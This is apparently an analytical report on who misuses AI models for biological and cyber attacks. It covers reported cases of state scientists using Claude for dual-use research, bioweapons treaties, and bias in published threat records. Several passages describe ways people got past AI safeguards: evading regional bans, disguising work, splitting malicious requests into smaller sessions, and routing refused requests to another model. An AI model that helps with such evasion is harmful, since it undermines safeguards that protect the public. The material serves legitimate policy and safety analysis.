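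Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because identifying them could endanger them. All the work was dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge could be used to make medicines or weapons. The venom researcher, for example, was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules in the catalogue can paralyse. Anthropic concludes that "state actors of concern" are carrying out significant dual-use research and want American models for it, but it does not interpret the cases as a sign that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent.

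Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company did not say how many. The search covered only state institutions, so it does not allow a comparison between trained scientists and novices. It does show that professional biologists in these institutions use Claude regularly, which an account of the risk based only on novices would leave out.

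### Whether any of it was weapons work

Two experts who reviewed the report before its release went further than Anthropic in describing the five cases. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat investigations, told Volz that he did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

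Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, doubts that anyone could tell from the published facts whether the project was connected with a weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens in the report occur naturally in various parts of the world and threaten public health today, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also funds research on diseases that could affect its troops. To establish a connection, he would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the funding and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

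Apart from the subject matter, Anthropic's strongest reason for suspicion is that the users got around its restrictions on their countries and in some cases disguised their work. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but he thinks it could equally mean that ambitious scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An unnamed specialist in AI and biosecurity made a similar point to Gounder, saying that researchers in blocked countries may simply want the help that their American and European colleagues already get.

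I find the sceptics more persuasive about what the cases prove. Everything in the table is consistent with legitimate research. The toxin researcher's request to keep the progress reports vague could reflect commercial or bureaucratic caution, or something worse. Even careful readers can misread a project's purpose. Gounder's summary describes the smallpox-related application as an attempt to make the viruses more dangerous, but Anthropic says it explicitly focused on weakening them. Because Anthropic withheld the names, outsiders cannot carry out the checks Koblentz proposes. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who dismissed the report as more claims "that cannot be verified".

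The sceptics' argument is limited, however, because a state programme would probably look much like these five cases from outside. Anthropic cites the Soviet bioweapons organisation Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of employees thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If a modern programme worked the same way, its scientists could describe their projects to Claude honestly without revealing what they were for. So although the five cases are weak evidence of weapons work, their innocent appearance does little to rule it out.

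Research on dangerous viruses can also cause a disaster that nobody intended. Ashish Jha coordinated the US response to COVID-19 under President Biden and now runs a company that looks for new biological threats. According to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), he worries less about a government choosing to use a biological weapon than about an accidental release from a deliberate programme. Anthropic also mentions laboratory accidents as a danger of the bird flu research. Only people with laboratories can have such accidents, and if AI lets them do more experiments with dangerous viruses, the risk grows even when their intentions are good. A misuse safety argument would normally leave out this risk because it covers only deliberate harm.

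### Why the filter let some of it through

The classifier hardly interfered with the venom and toxin projects and did not block the smallpox-related application. Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in the venom and toxin cases, because it is meant to keep known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects out of novices' reach.

A filter of this kind is suited to stopping novices because their needs are predictable. Someone who wants to copy a known weapon needs particular facts that experts can list in advance. An unsophisticated attacker is also more likely to say what the facts are for. A specialist developing something new uses the language of drug discovery to ask about molecules that are not on any list, and may sincerely be looking for a drug. The smallpox-related application got through for a different reason. Claude treated it as useful science because the project aimed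 to weaken a virus, but learning what weakens a virus can also reveal what makes it harmful.

The filter can stop experts as well as novices. It held back professional virologists in the chikungunya and bird flu cases because they were asking about subjects it covered. The subject of a request matters more than the user's skill, at least when the user relies on Claude alone. The chikungunya group's platform later sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered.

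The obvious remedy is to restrict more subjects, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When someone asks it about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, a weaker model answers instead. This mainly hinders legitimate scientists. Anthropic admits that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), calls the range of biological questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad.

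The wider filter may not protect much against experts. By August 2026, the weaker model that substituted for Fable was Opus 5, which wrote the smallpox-related grant application in an hour. A specialist who loses access to Fable therefore still gets a model that can design a study. As each new model is released and the previous one becomes the substitute, specialists will keep getting better help unless Anthropic also tightens the filters on the substitute.

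Anthropic now thinks that a classifier cannot allow beneficial work in these areas while blocking harmful work, because the two can look identical. It plans to offer its strongest biological capabilities through trusted access, checking who users are and where they work before admitting them. Like other vetting, this would stop novices, who have no laboratory affiliation, more reliably than scientists in state programmes, who may have real posts at respectable institutes and publication records.

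## Why states hack routinely but hold back from biological weapons

A scientist in a state laboratory may have the skills to misuse AI, but the government must also want a biological attack. People who expect different attackers in cyber and biology argue that governments want to hack every day but almost never want to spread a disease. This argument is about N, the number of attempts, in the formula for added risk. If a government never attempts a biological attack, a model adds nothing to the risk of a deliberate one, however much it could help the state's programme.

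### What each kind of attack offers a government

| Feature | Hacking | Biological attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use in peacetime | A daily source of intelligence | Rare, mainly assassination or sabotage |
| Control over who gets hurt | Usually good | Fair with a toxin, poor with a contagious disease |
| Risk to the attacker's own population | Usually small | High with a contagious disease |
| Deniability | Moderate | Potentially high, because an attack can look like a natural outbreak |
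| Law | No treaty bans spying as such | A treaty bans even making or keeping the weapon |
| Cost of failure | A lost tool or a banned account | Exposure, sanctions, perhaps retaliation |
| Chance to repeat | Thousands of attempts, with quick feedback | Few |

States hack more readily than they turn to biological weapons mainly because hacking lets them spy. A government wants to know what its rivals are planning in peacetime as well as in war, and its intelligence services already employ people to break into email systems. AI agents make those people faster, as GTG-20006's thefts from drone makers showed. The services can start using a model without a crisis or a new decision from their leaders. Access gained for spying, such as to a power company's network, can also be used later for sabotage.

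States have no everyday use for biological attacks as they do for hacking. Military biologists routinely use AI for research, like the projects at state institutions that Anthropic found among its users, but a government can sponsor that research for decades without attacking anyone.

Failure also costs much more in biology. Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds, about the rate CrowdStrike confirmed for Vapor Panda, and each failed break-in costs the attacker $50,000 in wasted effort. There are 19 failures for every success, so hacking pays if a success is worth more than $950,000. Now suppose a failed biological attack has the same odds but costs the government $10 billion in sanctions and lost trade. A success would have to be worth more than $190 billion. In general, the gain from a success has to exceed

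cost of a failure × (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance of success. If AI raised p from 5% to 50%, the required gain would fall from $190 billion to $10 billion, so a state's restraint is not independent of what AI can do. The sum leaves out the price of succeeding, though, which could include retaliation or an epidemic at home.

AI agents benefit especially from repeated attempts. An agent that tries a stolen password learns within seconds whether it works and can then try another. Nobody can test a biological weapon on its real targets in this way. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025), a study of why states adopt such weapons, quotes a Cambridge researcher who calls the move from design to physical testing "a significant pinch point".

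States can control cyberattacks better than contagious diseases, but not completely. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the US and UK governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. It even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. But the victims could rebuild their computers, and the software did not mutate. Cross and Carus think COVID-19 has made governments even less likely to release a contagious disease on purpose, because it showed how little anyone can predict or control a pandemic.

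Biological attacks, however, can be easier to deny than hacks. Investigators often name a government within months of a large hack, whereas the victims of a biological attack might not realise that anyone had attacked them. Cross and Carus regard this deniability as the main attraction of biological weapons for states. They expect governments to use them for assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, all of which are more useful to a state that can deny them. Russia's use of poisons against its opponents suggests that some leaders value such methods. In June 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on Russians over the fatal poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter.

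By this comparison, states have a strong reason to avoid causing pandemics and a much weaker one to avoid small, covert attacks. Such attacks have a low H in the formula, so they could be fairly common and still account for little of the expected harm.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its 189 members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. They must also destroy any they have, refuse to help others get them, and stop anyone on their territory from making them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use.

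The Biological Weapons Convention bans any germ or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", instead of listing forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. This wording covers organisms nobody had thought of when the treaty opened for signature in 1972, but it makes a violation hard to prove because an investigator has to show what the work was for.

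The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check whether its members comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention does. China declared under that treaty in 1997 that it had once had a small offensive chemical weapons programme, and international inspectors have since made more than 500 inspections to verify that it is gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. A country that suspects a breach of the biological treaty can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members, including Russia and China, can veto the Council's decisions. Members of the biological treaty also agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but this commitment is politically rather than legally binding, and a little over 110 of the 186 members at the time did so in 2024.

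Governments negotiated over a verification system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A new working group has verification on its agenda. After its August 2026 session, it had only five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Even if governments agreed on a system, it might not work, because weapons research and civilian research use much the same equipment. Inspectors would need very intrusive powers and could still miss a violation.

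The Biological Weapons Convention probably restrains states less than its near-universal membership suggests. Cross and Carus found that offensive programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the treaty took effect. They argue that states accepted the ban largely because they saw little use for the weapons. The political scientist Michelle Bentley gives more weight to a taboo against them. Both explanations fit the rarity of large attacks, but if AI makes the weapons more useful, restraint would weaken on Cross and Carus's account, whereas a taboo might hold.

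### What the US government says about other states

The latest available US findings are from April 2025 and cover the previous year. The State Department (2025) names four countries:

- Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention. The programme absorbed the Soviet one and can produce and deploy weapons for a range of military purposes.
- North Korea also has an offensive programme and is violating the convention. It can genetically engineer organisms and could probably deliver an agent covertly, for example with a sprayer or a poison pen.
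- Iran has not given up its intention to do research for offensive purposes. It keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate work into weapons production, but the department does not know whether its leaders ordered this.
- China ran an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and has not shown that it dismantled it. Military medical institutions carried out toxin research with possible weapons applications in 2024.

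In its entry on China, the department judges that the country is "probably" capable of using public AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, but it reports no case of China doing so.

The public version gives the department's conclusions but little of the intelligence behind them. When the department published its 2021 findings, a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed them as lacking "any conclusive evidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Moscow would presumably say so either way, but intelligence on biological weapons has a poor record. During the Second World War the Allies overestimated the German programme and largely missed the Japanese one, and US agencies later grossly underestimated the Soviet one. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, cites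 a study of the 44 countries suspected of having biological weapons programmes since 1915. It found that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 never had one. Suspicion was correct only about half the time, although a formal finding of a violation presumably rests on more evidence than the average suspicion.

Some of the evidence on Russia is construction that can be seen from outside. The State Department describes multi-million-dollar renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. The Pandora Report mentions a new laboratory of the highest containment level at a Russian military virology site, apparently the same site. A country could use such a laboratory for a weapons programme, but it would also need one to study Ebola safely.

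### Having a programme and using a weapon

The State Department defines a biological weapons programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire or keep biological agents "for use or potential use as a weapon". A government can have such a programme without planning an attack.

Most governments with biological weapons programmes never used the weapons on a large scale. Cross and Carus count about two dozen programmes since 1900 and one large-scale use, by Japan against China during the Second World War. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Some small attacks surely escaped notice, as those by Rhodesia and South Africa against guerrillas did for years. Historians are less likely to have missed a campaign as large as Japan's.

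Governments kept developing biological weapons despite their drawbacks. Some wanted to be able to retaliate in kind, and others wanted a quiet way to kill dissidents. But many programmes began because an influential scientist argued for one, and the military purpose came later, if at all. In Nazi Germany, the SS pursued offensive work even though Hitler had forbidden it. Weighing the benefits and drawbacks for a state can therefore explain why states rarely attack, but it doesn't reliably predict which states will do the research. Scientists would also be most likely to use an AI model at the research stage.

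A government can hide even a very large biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union ran the largest one, which employed tens of thousands of people. Soon after signing the convention, it created Biopreparat as a front for the programme, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Managers used cover stories to hide the purpose from much of the staff and told people only what their own tasks required. Western governments began to grasp the programme's size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

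A modern version might need fewer people in one place. INSS's *Bold New Bioweapons, Part 1*, from a US military research institute, suggests that a government could recruit a contractor in a neutral country to design or test one part of a weapon without revealing the larger plan. An AI model could also do some of those tasks without being told their purpose.

### Wanting a biological weapon and being able to make one

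If states mostly hold back, the remaining danger comes from people who want mass death. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted it, and had scientists, hundreds of millions of dollars and several years to work. It tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained of the smell, but there is no record of anyone catching the disease. Later genetic tests matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines.

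Aum's failure is evidence against inferring risk from motive alone. A group with a large N adds little danger if its chance of success stays near zero. A modern AI model might have caught some of Aum's scientific mistakes. It is less clear whether it could have fixed a secretive organisation in which few people could tell the leader that a project wasn't working.

Someone with the right training and access can succeed with far fewer resources. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory for many years, sent the letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council found that the scientific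 evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, whom it later cleared. Even if Ivins was innocent, the quality of the powder suggests the sender had training and a laboratory.

The 2001 anthrax letters make up a large share of the few recorded bioterrorist attacks. *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study that found 33 attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths. Almost a third of those attacks took place in the United States in 2001, and if the FBI is right, one trained man was responsible for them.

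State restraint is thus a reason to look beyond governments, but not at novices in particular. A trained scientist acting alone has no country to protect and may not care about getting caught. It is also unclear how many people of any skill level want to cause a pandemic. One essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* quotes an expert who said there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups around the world. Cross and Carus report that exhaustive searches for apocalyptic groups that might pursue a pandemic have found none. Both statements could be true, since a group can believe the world will end without trying to make it happen.

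### What could wear the restraint down

States avoid contagious weapons largely because they cannot control them, so better control would give them less reason to hold back. Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, argue that the US military still prepares for an enemy who sprays traditional agents over a wide area, although biotechnology has changed the threat. As Graham and colleagues summarise their case, AI and biotechnology could give China more tailored weapons for a regional war. China's nuclear arsenal would also make US threats of retaliation less believable, so China would have less to fear from getting caught. Mauroni and Cross concede that open sources do not prove China has an active offensive programme.

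Glenn Cross co-wrote both this warning and, with Carus, the sceptical study. The two conflict less than they appear to, because both predict limited attacks and neither predicts that a government will start a pandemic. A weapon that affected only one army's soldiers would be more tempting to use, but it would do less harm than a disease that spread freely. It would be worse if a government wrongly believed it could control its weapon. N would then rise because leaders expected a low H, but the actual H could be enormous.

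AI might also make attacks harder to trace, though it could equally help investigators. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis estimates that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25%. He guesses that about half of states' interest in these weapons comes from the chance to attack covertly, and that good attribution could remove at most half of that share. On his numbers, if attribution worked well and AI then made it useless, activity would rise by between a ninth and a third. That would be serious, but most of states' restraint would remain. Lewis calls part of this speculation. Attribution also doesn't deter terrorists who want credit for their attacks.

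A biological weapons programme can also cause a disaster by accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The outbreak ended there because anthrax does not spread easily from person to person, but a leaked contagious virus might keep spreading. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose four governments each run a programme with a one in 1,000 chance per year of accidentally releasing a pandemic virus. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one release is about 10%. If AI let each programme do twice as many dangerous experiments with no improvement in safety, the chance would rise to about 18%. Deterring attacks would not reduce this risk unless it also persuaded governments to close their programmes.

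Theft could put a biological weapon in the hands of people who couldn't make one. Aum Shinrikyo's members had to find and grow their own bacteria, and they got a harmless strain. Someone who stole a finished weapon from a state laboratory could skip that work and most of the other steps where an amateur would fail. According to the FBI, the material in the anthrax letters came from a laboratory that did legal, defensive work, and the person who took it was one of the scientists the army trusted to look after it.

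## What records of AI misuse can show about who does the most harm

Most of the public evidence on AI misuse comes from AI developers and cybersecurity companies, which describe attackers they caught and chose to write about. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 threat report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases show what a type of attacker can do, but they are much weaker evidence of how common that type is or how much of the total harm it causes.

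The published record is also small. OpenAI disrupted and reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but its total does not separate hackers from fraudsters or from people in countries where it offers no service (Anthropic, 2026).

Even with such a breakdown, the number of accounts would be a poor measure of the number of attackers. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025. Bans then rose almost eightfold, but the number of attackers probably did not grow as much. Some groups register accounts in bulk. Anthropic traced nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to one pool that the Chinese company Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities. Conversely, the single account behind the smallpox-related grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen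 unrelated customers.

### From an attack to a published case

An AI company can see an attack in its own records only if the attacker uses its model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, need not leave a record with any company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead anyway, and OpenAI learned this only because the user also had ChatGPT edit progress reports. Those reports described a much larger programme, with hundreds of staff and locally run models. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would have known of little more than the refused request.

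This blind spot probably hides state-linked groups more than others, because they can afford the hardware to run their own models and have good reason to keep their plans from American companies. A Chinese defence researcher whom Anthropic investigated ran a private model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software for attacks on air defences. But other attackers also run their own models, and the unattributed attack that Google reported in November 2026 used locally hosted models as well as leading commercial ones.

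Even when attackers use a monitored model, the company can miss the misuse. Filters are best at catching people who ask openly for something harmful. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building spyware, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller sessions. Some users also reach Claude through services that retain no conversations, as the virologists in the chikungunya case did, which leaves investigators with little to examine. Detected cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers, who are more likely to be novices, relative to careful attackers of every class.

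Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so a state scientist there breaks the rules just by using it, whatever the work. In both the venom and the toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for violating its regional policy. It would not have had that reason to ban a scientist doing the same work at a military institute in a permitted country. The six cases of conventional weapons work in the same report all involve people in China, Russia or Yemen. Most of the misuse may happen there, but a company that looked hardest at users from rival countries would get the same result.

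Investigators then decide which leads to follow. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an overview of the team's work, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. A government agency is presumably more likely to pass on a tip about a foreign spy than one about a credit card thief, which would add to the count of state-linked cases.

Investigators often have to rely on attackers' own accounts of the harm they did. OpenAI shut down a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them.

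The best evidence on how organisations decide which attacks to report publicly predates AI-assisted hacking. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's *A tale of two cybers* examines 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. It argues that the companies' free reports are mainly advertisements for their paid services, so the companies prefer to report attacks with unusual methods, prominent victims or perpetrators from rival states.

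Of the companies' reports, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as journalists and activists, and 22 focused on them. When the companies attributed such an attack to a country, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that the centres have their own bias, because they prioritise threats to civil society. But the comparison shows that two sets of accurate reports can give very different impressions of who the attackers are.

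AI companies sell models rather than security services, so their incentives differ somewhat from those of security companies. They still have reasons to prefer reporting foreign espionage over ordinary theft, because espionage cases are more useful to governments and attract more attention.

Investigators' preference for novel cases can also create a false trend. In November 2025 it was news that a state-linked group had handed most of a hacking campaign to AI. By September 2026 this was familiar, and a lone hacktivist doing the same was more novel. Some of the apparent shift from states to criminals and individuals may therefore reflect what investigators found interesting. The finding that criminals can now run such campaigns still holds.

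### How publication can reverse a ranking

Suppose that in one year criminals carry out 900 AI-assisted operations and state-linked groups carry out 100. Companies publish reports on 2% of the criminal operations and 40% of the state-linked ones, which makes 18 criminal cases and 40 state-linked cases. State-linked groups then account for 69% of the published cases but only 10% of the operations.

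The general relationship is

published ratio = true ratio × ratio of publication rates

which in this example is 40/18 = (100/900) × (40%/2%). A reader who knows only the published ratio cannot recover the true one without some idea of the publication rates. With 40 state-linked cases and 18 criminal ones in print, states carried out most of the operations only if companies were less than about 2.2 times as likely to publish a state-linked operation as a criminal one. A much larger difference in publication rates is easy to believe.

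The ranking can change again once harm comes in:

| | Criminals | State-linked groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 900 | 100 |
| Published cases | 18 | 40 |
| Average harm per operation | $1 million | $20 million |
| Total harm | $900 million | $2 billion |
| Share of the harm due to AI | 50% | 10% |
| Harm that AI adds | $450 million | $200 million |

In the example, criminals carry out more operations, but state-linked groups do more than twice as much harm in total. Criminals account for more of the harm that AI adds, because the example assumes that state-linked groups would have done most of their damage without it. That assumption is the hardest to check. If AI accounted for 23% of the state-linked harm instead of 10%, state-linked groups would account for more of the added harm than criminals.

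Published cases can also mislead about the average harm per operation. If companies publish the worst criminal cases, the 18 published cases might average $10 million in harm each. Someone who multiplied that by 900 would estimate total criminal harm at $9 billion, ten times the true figure.

On the other hand, because companies prefer to publish dramatic cases, the absence of such cases is more informative. A company that caught criminals stealing military secrets on the scale of GTG-20006's thefts would have strong reasons to publish the case, but none has done so. Such cases are therefore probably rare among criminals who use monitored models, though the record is much weaker evidence about criminals who don't.

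### Sophistication and language as clues

Counts of operations by class are also reliable only if investigators can tell the classes apart, and skill used to be one of their best clues. In the same invented year, with 100 state-linked operations and 900 criminal ones, suppose that without AI half of the state-linked operations would look sophisticated, compared with 2% of the criminal ones. A sophisticated operation would then have a 74% chance of being state-linked (50 out of 68). If AI raises those shares to 80% and 40%, the chance falls to 18% (80 out of 440). Sophistication is then a much weaker clue, even though state-linked groups have improved too.

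Investigators may find it hard to stop treating sophistication as a sign of state backing. Anthropic no longer considers it reliable, yet in its September 2026 report it attributed "state-grade tradecraft" to a Chinese user who researched microwave weapons, citing the breadth and sophistication of the research. The user had ranked sources by credibility and attached appendices of roughly 45 pages to briefings, which a model can help almost anyone do. The user also had Claude draft briefings for senior party, military or state security leaders, which is better evidence of a state link.

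Language is weak evidence for a similar reason. A model can write code comments in Russian for someone who doesn't speak it, and many Russian speakers have no connection to the Russian government. Anthropic describes a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold fake access to Claude and stole their customers' login details.

Several clues together are more convincing than one. OpenAI judged that people posing as a Hong Kong consultancy were probably in mainland China, because they wrote in the simplified characters typical of the mainland and mostly worked mainland business hours. Faking both for months would be tedious, so OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, but it does not show who employed them. Working hours are also weaker evidence when people use AI agents, which can run around the clock, as those of the student hackers in Changsha did.

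The Changsha case also shows how hard it can be to classify an operation even when investigators know a lot about the people involved. One of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their agents scanned foreign government networks, but Anthropic found that they limited their hands-on work to victims in China, which would be unusual for a foreign espionage team. They could have been contractors, or ambitious students building a reputation. Two analysts with the same facts would publish different totals if one recorded the students as state-linked and the other recorded them as unknown.

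Small errors of this kind matter when one class is much larger than the other. If investigators wrongly labelled 5% of the 900 criminal operations as state-linked, they would add 45 to the true 100. Criminals would then have carried out almost a third of the operations labelled state-linked.

AI companies have one advantage over other investigators because they can sometimes read what attackers write about their own work. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement gave ChatGPT progress reports that were evidence of the user's purpose and employer. Skill borrowed from an AI model can't provide that evidence. Users can lie about these things too, but a user who didn't expect OpenAI to read a progress report would have little reason to falsify it.

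### Where people have looked for biological misuse

In biology, the choice of where to look affects the conclusion even more because there are so few cases. A reader would worry about state scientists after reading only about Anthropic's 30-day sweep of state institutions, but about the general public after reading only the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of ChatGPT users.

Scientists also leave investigators more to study than novices do. The bird flu researcher left thousands of messages, while a novice who gives up after a filter blocks the first question leaves little to report. Anthropic chose to report on interactions that looked beneficial until investigators put them in context. That is a sensible way to find hidden programmes, but it makes professionals more likely to be included.

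Suppose that 50 state scientists and 1,000 novices misuse a model. Investigators find 60% of the scientists, because they check state institutions one by one, but only 1% of the novices. Their records would then cover 30 scientists and 10 novices, so scientists would be three-quarters of the known cases but less than 5% of the misusers. If AI increased each scientist's chance of a successful attack by 100 times as much as each novice's, and everyone in both groups attempted one, the scientists would account for most of the added risk despite their small number. But evidence for that would have to come from what is known about each group's abilities and intentions, because the case counts mainly reflect where investigators looked.

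### What zero attacks can rule out

Nobody has publicly documented a successful biological attack that depended on AI. It is tempting to treat this as evidence that the danger is small, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much comfort it offers. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the data do not reject at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is approximately

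p = 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can say with 95% confidence that the risk of death is below about 3%, but not that it is zero. They advised using the rule only when there are more than 30 cases.

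For attacks over time, the equivalent bound is three divided by the number of years without an attack. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so about four years had passed without an attack by December 2026. The upper bound on the average rate is therefore 0.75 attacks a year, which would be catastrophic if the attacks were large.

Experts worry about much lower rates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters, the median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Ruling out a 1.5% risk would take about 200 years without such an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a scenario in which AI lets many more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks. In that scenario,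 the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%, and ruling out the higher figure would take about 300 years without one.

Four years without an epidemic provide little evidence for choosing between such forecasts. The chance of seeing no epidemic in that time is about 99% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 94% if it is 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 49%.

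The rule is no easier to apply to attempts than to years. In the earlier invented example, novices dominated if AI raised each one's chance of success by more than three in 10,000. Ruling out a chance that high would take about 10,000 failed attempts in a row.

The rule also assumes independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, and biological attacks may not meet those assumptions. Aum Shinrikyo's repeated releases of the same harmless anthrax strain would not count as independent trials, because they shared the same fault. The probability isn't constant either, since models keep improving. Only about eight months had passed since Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the bound for models at least that capable is 4.5 attacks a year.

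The bound also depends on observers recognising the event. A surgeon knows when a patient has died, but a biological attack can look like a natural outbreak, and investigators may never learn that the attacker used AI. If investigators would recognise only half of AI-enabled biological attacks, the bound doubles to 1.5 a year.

These bounds are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the risk below 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old dye. When they combined the data with a reasonable prior belief based on the old dye, the 95% bound fell to 0.11%. Similarly, biological attacks were rare before AI, which is a good reason to think the true rate is far below 0.75 a year. But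 that confidence comes from the earlier history and from judgements about how much AI changes the rate, and four years without an attack add very little to it.

### Data that would settle the question

For hacking, better records could answer much of the question. AI companies and security firms would need to publish:

- The number of confirmed malicious operations by each class of attacker, including those they never write up, with a separate category for unknown attackers.
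- How they searched, including how many users they reviewed in each group and how many cases began with a tip or a regional ban.
- How confident they are in each attribution, and why.
- Estimates of harm based on victims' records where possible, with a judgement of what the attackers would have achieved without AI.
- The share of AI-assisted break-ins that involved only locally run models, which firms that help victims are best placed to estimate.

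A company could use a fairly small random sample to estimate the state-linked share of the operations on its platform. If the true share were a tenth, 140 randomly chosen operations would give an estimate within about five percentage points of it, at 95% confidence. Guru and colleagues had a much larger sample, but it wasn't random. A random sample would probably miss the rare operations that do the most damage, so companies would also need a full count of those.

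Even perfect records of successful biological attacks would take centuries to show who does the most harm. Records of failed and abandoned attempts would accumulate faster, and would be more useful if they included who made each attempt, what help AI gave and at which step the attempt ended. If several novices got as far as growing a dangerous virus, that would be strong evidence of what novices can do, even if none of them released it.

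## How a misuse safety argument should choose its exclusions in each domain

Developers have to decide which attackers their safeguards should stop, even though they lack reliable records of who does the most harm. They can exclude a class of attackers openly, as Clymer and colleagues did by limiting their argument to people with less than $30,000. They can also do it by omission, by promising to stop one kind of attacker without mentioning the rest. Readers can judge either choice only if they know how much danger the excluded class poses and why the developer left it out.

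### Which attackers current policies cover

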